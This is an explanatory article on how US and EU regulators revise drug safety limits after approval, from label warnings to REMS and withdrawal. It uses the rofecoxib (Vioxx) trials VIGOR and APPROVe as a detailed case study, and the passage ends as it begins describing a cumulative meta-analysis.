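# Postmarket Drug Safety Revisions: From Label Warnings to Market Withdrawal

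## How a drug's safety limits are changed after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then, some 20 million people had reportedly taken it, according to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

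Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines in use. It usually starts with a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a drug and a harm. A signal justifies investigation but does not prove the link. If the investigation supports the link, the regulator or the company can revise the label (the official prescribing information), set conditions on who can prescribe and receive the drug, or end its sale.

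### Why approval trials miss harms

Companies test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval, occasionally on tens of thousands. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug approvals, takes it as given that trials of this size cannot predict what will happen when millions of people use the drug. It adds that a first year on the market without new safety problems shows only that any undetected risk is low.

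The arithmetic is short. Suppose a drug injures a fraction $p$ of the people who take it, and $n$ people take it in trials. The chance of seeing no injury at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest risk that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no one in a group of $n$ people experiences a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 5,000 patients the limit is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. A drug that causes liver failure in about one user in 1,700 therefore has a one-in-twenty chance of producing no cases in trials on 5,000 people, and it would then cause about 600 cases in its first million users. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the chance that 5,000 patients produce no cases is about 61%.

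The $n$ in the formula counts only people who took the drug long enough for the injury to develop. If an injury takes a year to develop and only 500 of the 5,000 people took the drug for a year, the limit is 3/500, ten times higher. FDA's *Drug Safety Communications*, the agency's page of public safety notices, gives both widespread and long-term use as reasons why side effects are found after approval.

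Approval trials also leave out some groups of patients. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, which contains the main federal drug law, requires the FDA to arrange for prompt study of safety in groups that these trials missed or under-represented, such as older people, people with other illnesses, pregnant women and children. Even a large trial that finds no safety problems in fairly healthy 50-year-olds is weak evidence that a drug is safe for 80-year-olds with heart disease.

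### Why a rise in heart attacks is hard to see

The rule of three suits injuries that hardly ever happen without the drug. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women began taking for nausea in 1957, caused such injuries. Children were born with missing or shortened limbs, a defect so unusual that individual doctors noticed it. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) describes a doctor's letter to *The Lancet* in January 1962 that reported 52 affected children. The maker had already withdrawn the drug from the German market in November 1961.

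A heart attack in a 60-year-old with arthritis does not raise the same suspicion, because 60-year-olds have heart attacks anyway. To find out whether a drug causes more of them, researchers have to compare how often they occur in people who take it and in similar people who don't. In a hypothetical trial, 5,000 people take a new painkiller for a year and 5,000 similar people take a placebo. In the placebo group, 20 people have a heart attack, which gives a background rate of 4 per 1,000 a year. The background rate is how often an illness occurs in similar people who do not take the drug. In the painkiller group, 30 people have a heart attack, so their absolute risk (the probability of the event over the period) is 6 per 1,000. The relative risk is the risk in people taking the drug divided by the risk in the comparison group, or 6/4 = 1.5. The absolute increase is 2 per 1,000, so if a million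 people took the drug for a year, 2,000 of them would have a heart attack they would otherwise have escaped, more than three times the toll of the liver injury in the earlier example.

But the difference between 30 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Here it runs from a relative risk of about 0.85 to 2.6. That range includes 1, which means no effect, so the company could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But it also includes a risk more than twice the normal one, so the result does not show that the drug is safe. A trial would need about 19,500 people in each group, nearly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true relative risk of 1.5 at this background rate.

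By contrast, if an injury has a background rate of one in a million, the expected number of chance cases among the same 5,000 users is 0.005, so three cases would be cause for alarm.

### The regulator's options, from mildest to most severe

The mildest option is a safety communication, a public notice to patients and health professionals. The FDA alone decides whether to issue one, and it does not wait for proof. According to its answers to common questions, the notices often contain information the agency is still analysing because there is too little evidence, the studies are unreliable or their results conflict. The notices are not binding, but the FDA asks doctors to consider the information when prescribing and to counsel affected patients. It sometimes advises patients to keep taking the drug until they have spoken to a health professional.

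Changes to the label come next, and it matters which section a risk appears in. While rofecoxib was on sale, the Code of Federal Regulations required separate sections for Warnings and Precautions. These rules still apply to older drugs and are set out in *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, in the online edition of the Code (eCFR). The Precautions section covers any special care that a practitioner should take to use the drug safely and effectively, and a risk doesn't have to be serious to appear there. The Warnings section is for serious reactions and hazards. The company must add a warning "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of an association", even if no one has proved that the drug is the cause. Coca and colleagues write that the FDA required only heart-related precautions for rofecoxib.

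Newer labels combine the two sections under the heading Warnings and Precautions. FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) gives the current test as reasonable evidence of a causal association, which still falls short of a definitive finding. The guidance lists what to look at:

- how often people report the event
- whether it is more frequent on the drug than on placebo or a comparison drug
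- whether higher doses produce more of it
- whether it fits the drug's pharmacology
- whether the timing fits
- what happens when a patient stops the drug and starts again
- whether related drugs cause it

It also tells companies to replace empty phrases like "use with caution" with a specific step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring.

A company can add or strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. It files a "changes being effected" supplement and may ship the drug with the new wording as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. A notice in the Federal Register (2008) limits this option to changes that are based on newly acquired information and meet the same standard of reasonable evidence. The company is responsible for revising the label, while doctors can still prescribe the drug and pharmacists can still dispense it.

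A boxed warning is the most prominent warning on a US drug label, set in a box at the top. According to its guidance, the FDA ordinarily requires one in any of three situations: an adverse reaction is so serious in proportion to the drug's benefit that a doctor must consider it before prescribing, careful use can prevent the reaction or make it milder, or the FDA has approved the drug only with restrictions. The evidence usually comes from patients, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough. Doctors still decide whether to prescribe a drug that has a boxed warning.

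A contraindication names a situation in which doctors should not use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. It may apply to pregnant women, people with liver disease or patients taking a second drug that makes the combination dangerous. Under the guidance, a contraindication based on a reaction that doctors have already observed ordinarily requires a well-established causal relationship, while a warning requires only reasonable evidence. A label can therefore carry a boxed warning for years before the evidence supports a contraindication. Strong animal data or the known behaviour of a drug class can also justify a contraindication before any patient has been harmed. A contraindication is an instruction in the prescribing information and does not itself stop pharmacies from dispensing the drug.

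In the United States, a restricted-use program for a drug is called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lets the FDA require one after approval if the agency learns of new safety information and finds the program necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. When the FDA considers a REMS at the time of approval, it must consider how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug helps, how long they will take it, how serious the adverse events are, how often those events occur without the drug, and whether the drug is a new molecule.

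Some programs involve little more than a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The FDA can require stricter measures, which the law calls elements to assure safe use, only if it concludes that it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. For a drug already on sale without them, it must also conclude that milder measures are not enough. The stricter measures can limit prescribing to doctors with special training or certification, require pharmacies to be certified, confine dispensing to places such as hospitals, make each prescription depend on a laboratory result, or require every patient to join a registry. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, written for members of the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the doctor's role as selecting suitable patients, counselling them, documenting safe conditions and reporting adverse events. The company is legally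 responsible for the program and may not ship the drug if it fails to comply. It must also assess the program at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year. The law forbids measures that unduly burden patients' access to the drug, particularly for people who have life-threatening diseases or live in rural areas.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees the FDA, may suspend a drug's approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary must first find that the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, and cannot delegate this decision to the FDA.

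Withdrawal of approval is the final step, and the government must first give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the government can withdraw approval if experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe under the conditions for which the FDA approved it. It can also do so if new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". This ground is easier to meet because the government only has to show that the original case for safety no longer holds, not that the drug is dangerous. Other grounds are a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness and an untrue statement of material fact in the application. The company has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court says otherwise. Nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an effective approval,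 so suspension and withdrawal both cut off supply.

### What changed in 2007

For most of this history, the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, including when a company failed to correct a false or misleading label after written notice. But it could not simply order specific wording onto the label of a drug already on sale, so it negotiated. Rofecoxib shows how long that could take. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, told its 2004 hearing that Merck gave the FDA the results of a large trial with a worrying number of heart attacks in June 2000. He said the agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001 and the label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results.

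Congress recognised the limits of the FDA's authority over labels and gave it new powers in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), according to an official notice reproduced by Justia (2013). *Around the Globe*, a column in the drug developers' trade magazine DIA Global Forum, says the agency can now require revisions and set deadlines, where it used to rely on voluntary updates.

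The FDA can require a label change when it learns of new safety information. Under the law, this information can come from a trial, an adverse event report, a study after approval, the medical literature, the agency's own surveillance of medical data, or a new analysis of existing data. It must concern a serious risk, meaning death, immediate danger of death, hospitalization, lasting incapacity, a birth defect, or an event that may need treatment to prevent one of these. The statute then sets the following timetable.

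| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the company that the label needs new information | FDA | "Promptly"; no number of days |
| Propose new wording, or explain why no change is warranted | Company | 30 days |
| Discuss any disagreement | Both | 30 days from the company's response, unless the FDA extends it |
| Order the change | FDA | 15 days from the end of discussions |
| Submit the wording in the order | Company | 15 days from the order |
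| Appeal instead | Company | 5 days from receiving the order |

The steps add up to 90 days without an extension or an appeal, and the FDA can shorten them to protect public health. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding, according to FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guidance on the procedure. Rofecoxib brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, so the maximum fine would have equalled less than four hours of its sales. A stronger threat than the fines is that a company in violation may not ship the drug, and the government can seize it or seek an injunction.

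The timetable starts only after the FDA has decided that a label should change. Had it existed in 2000, it would have limited the negotiations over rofecoxib's label but not the eight months that passed before the agency's advisers met. It does not cover over-the-counter medicines or minor side effects, and according to an internal FDA procedure, it does not apply to changes the agency merely requests. Makers of generic drugs usually wait until the FDA has approved the original manufacturer's new label, and then have 30 days to copy it.

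The FDA rarely issues formal orders to change a label. Its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists about 70 between July 2008 and March 2026, most to makers of generics and only four since the start of 2020. The Federal Register gives an estimate of 36 rebuttals a year, compared with 351 companies posting revised labels. Companies probably agree because they know the FDA can now order the changes, though these figures don't show how often they would have agreed anyway.

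FDAAA also allowed the FDA to require new research on a drug already on sale, to assess a known serious risk, follow up a signal or look for a harm that existing data suggest. Before the law, according to the drug-reference publisher Skyscape, the agency could demand research commitments before approving a drug but could not enforce them afterwards. The FDA may require a study only if adverse event reports and its surveillance system will not provide enough information, and a clinical trial only if a study will not. The company must submit a timetable and report on its progress, and it violates the law if it misses the timetable without good cause.

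The same Act created REMS. Once the FDA tells a company that an approved drug needs one, the company normally has 120 days to propose it. The RAPS handbook quotes the view that these programs added options between keeping a drug on the market and removing it. For a drug such as rofecoxib, a REMS would have been an enforceable option that went further than a stronger label but stopped short of withdrawal.

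### The European route

In the European Union, one body recommends changes to a medicine's safety limits and others decide whether to adopt them. Since 2012 the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), part of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has assessed safety signals and recommended new warnings, restrictions, suspension or removal. In a full safety review of a medicine with a single EU-wide authorisation, PRAC's recommendation goes to the EMA's main committee on human medicines and then to the European Commission, which makes a binding decision. If member states authorised the medicine separately, the recommendation goes to a group that represents the national regulators. Each country carries out the group's position if it is unanimous, but the Commission decides if the group reaches only a majority. A medicine can lose its authorisation if it is harmful or if its benefits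 no longer outweigh its risks. A single country can also suspend a medicine immediately when public health urgently requires it.

### Why companies usually withdraw drugs themselves

Most drugs that leave the market for safety reasons do so because the company stops selling them. This is largely because a company that sees the FDA preparing to act has little to gain by waiting for a formal finding against it. In the United States, a contested withdrawal requires a hearing and perhaps an appeal, which delays the FDA while patients keep taking the drug. The company would spend that time defending a product whose dangers were in the news, and each new patient it harmed could sue. Seven weeks after rofecoxib was withdrawn, Senator Orrin Hatch complained at the Senate Finance Committee hearing that lawyers were already advertising for rofecoxib clients.

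A company can therefore make a "voluntary" withdrawal before anyone asks for it or just before it would be ordered to. The withdrawal also leaves the drug's approval in place. According to the FDA's draft guidance, a company must keep updating the label of a drug it no longer sells until the government formally withdraws approval. Merck's decision to withdraw rofecoxib was voluntary in this legal sense, and by Hatch's account the company made it within a week of receiving new data.

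## The rofecoxib trials, 1999 to 2004

Data from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, ended the drug's sale. An earlier trial had found a worrying number of heart attacks by March 2000, but it took another four and a half years to settle what that result meant, partly because of how the drug works and partly because of what each trial compared it with.

### Why the drug might spare the stomach and promote clots

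Rofecoxib is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. These drugs relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins and related chemical messengers. The enzyme has two main forms. COX-1 is always active in many tissues, and its products help maintain the stomach lining and cause platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, to clump. COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue, where its products cause pain and swelling.

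Older NSAIDs block both COX-1 and COX-2, so they relieve pain but can damage the stomach lining. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues write in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* that ulcers develop in 15 to 30% of people who take these drugs regularly. The paper cites an estimate that complications such as bleeding put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital each year and kill 16,500. The case for developing rofecoxib was that a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain just as well without damaging the stomach lining.

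Blocking only COX-2 could also affect clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump together and narrows blood vessels. Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks by stopping platelets from making it. Prostacyclin has the opposite effects to thromboxane, and the body makes most of it with COX-2. A drug that blocks only COX-2 lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which could tip the balance towards clotting. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe this mechanism but add that nobody knew how it related to the heart attacks and strokes in patients.

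Rofecoxib users might have more heart attacks than naproxen users simply because rofecoxib lacks an aspirin-like effect. Rofecoxib might also cause clots, in which case its users would have more heart attacks than people who take nothing. Only a comparison with placebo could distinguish these explanations. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate Finance Committee that Merck scientists had predicted a difference from aspirin-like drugs by November 1996 and knew by April 1998 of evidence that COX-2 inhibitors reduce prostacyclin. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that the 1996 discussions were about protection by the older drugs, and that nobody then had even a theory that a COX-2 inhibitor could do harm.

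### The evidence at approval

Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency knew of the laboratory evidence on clotting before it approved rofecoxib. She said its reviewers therefore examined the heart data in Merck's application very closely. The application covered about 5,000 patients, a large number for a new drug, and the reviewers saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

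Most of those patients had taken rofecoxib only briefly. According to Psaty's account of the FDA's review, 371 people had taken 12.5 mg a day for more than a year and 381 had taken 25 mg for that long. Another 272 had taken 50 mg for at least six months. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on rofecoxib, but a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time if the drug had no effect.

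The FDA's medical officer wrote that it was impossible to tell from the data with complete certainty whether rofecoxib raised the risk, and that a larger database was needed. Kweder called this a theoretical concern without evidence, and said it was "pretty reassuring" that no excess was visible in 5,000 patients. That much reassurance is hard to justify for a drug people would take for years, when only 752 people had been treated for more than a year.

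About six of those 752 people would have had a heart attack, stroke or other clot in a year without the drug, based on the placebo rate later seen in APPROVe. If the drug had doubled the risk, there would have been only about six more cases, spread over many small studies.

Study 090, in which 978 patients took low-dose rofecoxib, placebo or nabumetone (an older NSAID) for six weeks, may have given an earlier warning. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004) that Merck performed the study before the drug's approval in May 1999 and that it showed nearly seven times the risk of heart attack. But *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) dates the study's submission to the FDA to 2000. Psaty's testimony fits the later date, since he cites Study 090 from the FDA's February 2001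 review and not from its approval review.

Both dates could be right, because Graham gives the date Merck ran the study, and Jüni and colleagues give the date the FDA received it. If so, the FDA could not have considered the study at approval, though Merck might have known the result. The study was also very small for this purpose. Following 978 people for six weeks gives about 113 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for a year). One would expect about one event in that time, so a sevenfold increase means only a handful of patients had one. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial, and one was already under way.

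### VIGOR

Merck started the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial in January 1999. Earlier endoscopy studies had shown that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers than older NSAIDs, but many ulcers never cause symptoms. VIGOR tested whether patients taking rofecoxib would also have fewer bleeds, perforations, obstructions and painful ulcers.

Bombardier and colleagues enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. They randomly assigned 4,047 to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Kweder explained that if the stomach tolerated 50 mg, the FDA could be comfortable about lower doses. The trial had no placebo group, because people with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief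 for months.

The trial excluded anyone taking aspirin, because aspirin itself causes bleeding and would have made the drugs harder to compare. It also excluded people who had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year, or a stroke in the previous two years. Independent committees judged possible heart attacks and strokes for a future pooled analysis, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The trial's design did not call for a separate analysis of these events.

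The two drugs worked equally well against arthritis. The main safety results, including the fuller heart data that the FDA reviewed, were as follows.

| Events per 100 patient-years | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed upper gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Complicated gut events, such as severe bleeding | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Heart attacks | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined | 1.30 | 0.67 |

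Rofecoxib halved the rate of gut events compared with naproxen, as Merck had hoped, but heart attacks were about five times as common. Deaths from cardiovascular causes occurred in 0.2% of each group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen later reported in *Expression of Concern* that the published article had left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, which made the difference somewhat smaller. The article also described the result as a reduction on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, rather than an increase on rofecoxib. The two descriptions are arithmetically equivalent, but the article's wording suggests that naproxen prevented heart attacks, not that rofecoxib caused them.

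Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that if 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer gastrointestinal events, about eight of them complicated or severe, but six more heart attacks. People usually recover fully from the gastrointestinal events, but about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. The balance could be worse outside the trial. In one study of ordinary users, 42% of those on rofecoxib had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and a fivefold increase in heart attack risk adds more heart attacks among people whose risk is already high.

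### The naproxen hypothesis

The board monitoring VIGOR's safety knew of the heart attacks in December 1999, and Merck received the preliminary results in March 2000. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks, naproxen had prevented them, or both. Merck decided that naproxen had prevented them. For this naproxen hypothesis to explain the whole difference, four things had to be true:

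- Naproxen taken twice a day stops platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does.
- This effect prevents heart attacks in people with rheumatoid arthritis.
- The protection is strong enough to produce a fivefold difference.
- Rofecoxib does not raise the risk of heart attack itself.

Gilmartin told the Senate Finance Committee that a pharmacological study had found that naproxen had a strong aspirin-like effect on platelets when people took it twice a day, as they did in VIGOR. No trial had shown that naproxen itself prevented heart attacks, but it was reasonable to think that this effect would prevent some. Aspirin does, and Gilmartin said that trials of two similar NSAIDs had shown protection. People with rheumatoid arthritis also had more to gain because they have a raised risk of heart disease.

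The weak point of the naproxen explanation was that naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to lower the rate from 0.74 to 0.15. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevented 25 to 30%, and Psaty used observational studies to estimate 15 to 20% for naproxen. Even if naproxen did prevent 30%, the naproxen group's rate without the drug would have been about 0.21, and the rate on rofecoxib would still be three and a half times as high.

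Chance could have explained part of the gap. The published confidence interval for naproxen's relative risk ran from 0.1 to 0.7. The upper limit corresponds to a 30% reduction, so an aspirin-sized effect was just compatible with the article's figures. Even on those figures, Merck's explanation required both a real benefit from naproxen and a large contribution from chance. Including the three missing heart attacks lowers the upper limit to roughly 0.6, and the interval no longer includes an aspirin-sized effect.

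Merck relied on comparisons with placebo to support its claim that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart. After seeing VIGOR's results, it looked at the safety data from two continuing trials in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment and found no difference between rofecoxib and placebo. The trials done for approval had shown none either. The trials in elderly people were the best evidence for the claim in 2000, because the patients were old enough to have a substantial number of heart attacks. But these trials used lower doses than VIGOR, so they could not rule out a danger at 50 mg.

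Because VIGOR had no placebo group, Mukherjee (2001) compared its heart attack rates with those on placebo in four trials of aspirin. The rate was 0.52% a year on placebo and 0.74% on rofecoxib, which suggested that rofecoxib was harmful. The comparison is unreliable because, unlike VIGOR, the aspirin trials mostly enrolled people without rheumatoid arthritis. The rate in VIGOR's naproxen group was far below 0.52%, as one would expect if naproxen were protective.

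A long trial of either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib against placebo would have directly tested Merck's hypothesis that naproxen protected the heart. If Merck was right, patients on naproxen would have far fewer heart attacks than those on placebo, and patients on rofecoxib would have about as many. Merck could also have repeated VIGOR with every patient taking low-dose aspirin. Aspirin would block platelets in both groups, so if Merck was right, most of naproxen's advantage should disappear. Merck could not ethically give placebo to people in chronic pain for years, but it could give it to people who did not need a painkiller. It eventually planned to combine the heart data from three placebo-controlled trials on bowel polyps, prostate cancer and colorectal cancer, with about 24,000 patients in total.

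Merck presented the naproxen hypothesis with more confidence than the evidence allowed. In a 2001 press release, it claimed to confirm the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". That September, the FDA called the claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter and pointed out that the naproxen explanation was hypothetical.

### The advisory committee and the 2002 label

In February 2001 the FDA took VIGOR to its Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, and added two members from its cardiology committee. The agency's medical officer had concluded that heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Another FDA reviewer, Dr Targum, looked only at the cardiovascular data. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that Targum was concerned about the 50 mg dose but could not say how far the finding applied to other patients. Targum recommended adding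 the information to the label and studying the question further.

The advisory committee asked the FDA to make sure that continuing trials could measure cardiovascular events properly. The FDA did so and helped fund a study of medical records at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. Merck also submitted a new three-month trial that compared a lower dose of rofecoxib with naproxen in about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis, including some on low-dose aspirin. There were very few cardiovascular events, and Kweder said the result did not support applying VIGOR's findings to lower doses. But a three-month trial with so few events could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk.

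Rofecoxib got a new label in April 2002, after a 22-month wait. Kweder said such a change normally takes several months at most. She and Gilmartin attributed the delay to the extra data that Merck was collecting and the FDA was reviewing. Senator Grassley thought the agency had let itself be manipulated.

The label now described the higher cardiovascular risk relative to naproxen, including the risk of heart attacks. It also included the Alzheimer's data, which showed no increase over placebo after 14 months, and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. In the same month, the FDA approved 25 mg of rofecoxib for a new use, rheumatoid arthritis.

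The 2002 label listed the cardiovascular risk under Precautions, not Warnings. When Grassley asked why, Kweder said that it was hard to decide what belonged in which section and that the FDA was about to merge them. She said the agency had aimed to give doctors accurate information and enough context to understand it. This does not fully answer the question, because the sections were still separate in 2002, and a fivefold difference in heart attacks in a randomised trial of 8,000 people seems to count as the reasonable evidence required for a warning. The best counterargument is that if naproxen explained the difference, as the placebo data suggested, there was no association between rofecoxib and heart attacks.

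Psaty contrasted this with the boxed warnings that the FDA added to oestrogens and progestins after a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found cardiovascular harm. He said it was unclear why the FDA had treated the drugs differently. One relevant difference is that that trial compared hormones with placebo, so nobody could attribute the result to a protective effect of the comparison drug.

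### APPROVe

APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) supplied the missing placebo comparison. Bresalier and colleagues randomly assigned 2,586 people who had recently had a bowel polyp removed to take either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo daily for three years. Enrolment began in February 2000, a month before Merck received VIGOR's results. The investigators at first excluded people on low-dose aspirin, but after VIGOR they allowed up to 20% of participants to take it.

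Outside experts who did not know which treatment each patient had received confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clots in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Heart attacks made up much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. Rofecoxib caused about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took it for a year.

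Naproxen could not explain this result, and blood pressure apparently could not either. Systolic pressure rose by an average of 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell slightly on placebo, but adjusting for blood pressure lowered the relative risk only from 1.92 to 1.87. After VIGOR, it was unclear whether the danger was confined to the 50 mg dose. APPROVe found it at 25 mg, a dose in ordinary daily use.

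The trial had no formal rule for stopping early. Its external safety board reviewed the results periodically. In September 2004, the board and the trial's steering committee recommended ending the trial about two months early.

### Whether the risk began only after 18 months

Merck announced that the risk appeared only after 18 months of continuous use, a claim based on analyzing the trial's first 18 months separately from the later period. The 2005 article by Bresalier and colleagues repeated the claim. If it was true, people who had taken rofecoxib for only a few months had not been harmed, and any who sued Merck had a weak case.

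| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

These figures are weak evidence that the first 18 months were safe. The confidence interval for that period includes both 1 and 1.92, the relative risk for the whole trial, so the risk could have nearly doubled from the start. The investigators also divided the trial into these periods after seeing the data. Most of the contrast between the periods comes from the placebo group, where the rate fell by two thirds. If that rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk in the later period would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45.

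The article supported its claim that the increase in risk began after 18 months with a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed over time, and reported a P value of 0.01. According to its methods section, the test used the logarithm of time. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction stating that the analysts had used time itself, and that the planned test gave a P value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction also removed the statements about 18 months. This took away the main statistical support for a delay, though it did not prove that the risk began earlier.

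Other evidence suggested that the risk began earlier. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician, told the Senate Finance Committee that the difference in VIGOR began to appear at about six weeks, though that trial used twice the dose and compared rofecoxib with naproxen rather than placebo. In APPROVe, heart failure and fluid in the lungs became more common on rofecoxib after about five months, eventually affecting 17 patients, compared with 4 on placebo. The outside experts did not review these cases, which involved a different kind of harm from clots. In Merck's favor, the Alzheimer's trials had shown no early excess over placebo.

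The 2005 analysis also excluded events more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. About a third of the rofecoxib group had left treatment early, compared with a quarter of the placebo group, and high blood pressure was one of the most common reasons. The final analysis, published in 2008, followed patients after they stopped treatment. It counted 59 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, compared with 34 and 18 in the 2005 article under the same definition. The relative increase was similar with the extra follow-up, so it did not depend on excluding later events among patients who quit.

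### The withdrawal

Gilmartin gave the Senate Finance Committee a timeline of the decision. A representative of APPROVe's safety board telephoned Merck on the evening of 23 September 2004 and sent the data the next morning. Merck called the FDA on 27 September, met its officials on the 28th and announced the withdrawal on the 30th. Gilmartin believed that Merck could have kept selling rofecoxib with the new data on its label, but he said the company chose not to because patients had other treatments and the data raised questions.

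Graham applied the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe to American use of the drug and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. Kweder answered that such figures came from a mathematical model with many assumptions and did not count real deaths. Gilmartin called them speculation but offered no estimate of his own. The range depends on treating trial patients as typical users and on assumptions about how long people took each dose. But with about 20 million users, even a small increase in individual risk would mean thousands of heart attacks.

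The FDA regarded APPROVe as the first demonstration that rofecoxib was more dangerous than placebo, and as support for the earlier signal from VIGOR. Kweder also credited the result to the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". This gives the agency too much credit, since Merck had designed APPROVe to study polyps and begun enrolling patients before anyone at the FDA had seen VIGOR's results. The agency's contribution was to press for careful monitoring of cardiovascular events in trials already running.

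Merck said that its randomised trials had shown no excess risk compared with placebo until APPROVe, and that it acted within days of that finding. Gilmartin still attributed the higher rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib in VIGOR to naproxen's protective effect: "That was our conclusion then and that is our conclusion today." That explanation depended partly on rofecoxib not raising the risk itself, but APPROVe had by then shown that it did, at half the dose used in VIGOR.

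## Pooled trial data: how early the risk could have been seen

Most of Merck's rofecoxib trials recorded too few heart attacks to show on their own whether the drug raised the risk. VIGOR recorded enough but had no placebo group, and APPROVe did not produce a result until September 2004. Combining the trials might have given an answer sooner. Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 of them and concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier. Merck had been pooling its own trials since 2000 and had found no difference from placebo. Both sides used much of the same data and disagreed mainly about which trials to combine and which events to count.

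### How a cumulative meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials into a single estimate. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation after each new trial to show when an effect became visible.

Jüni and colleagues looked for every randomised trial that compared 12.5 to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day with placebo or another NSAID in adults with arthritis or similar long-term conditions. They found 32 trials but could get heart data for only 18, with a total of 25,273 patients.

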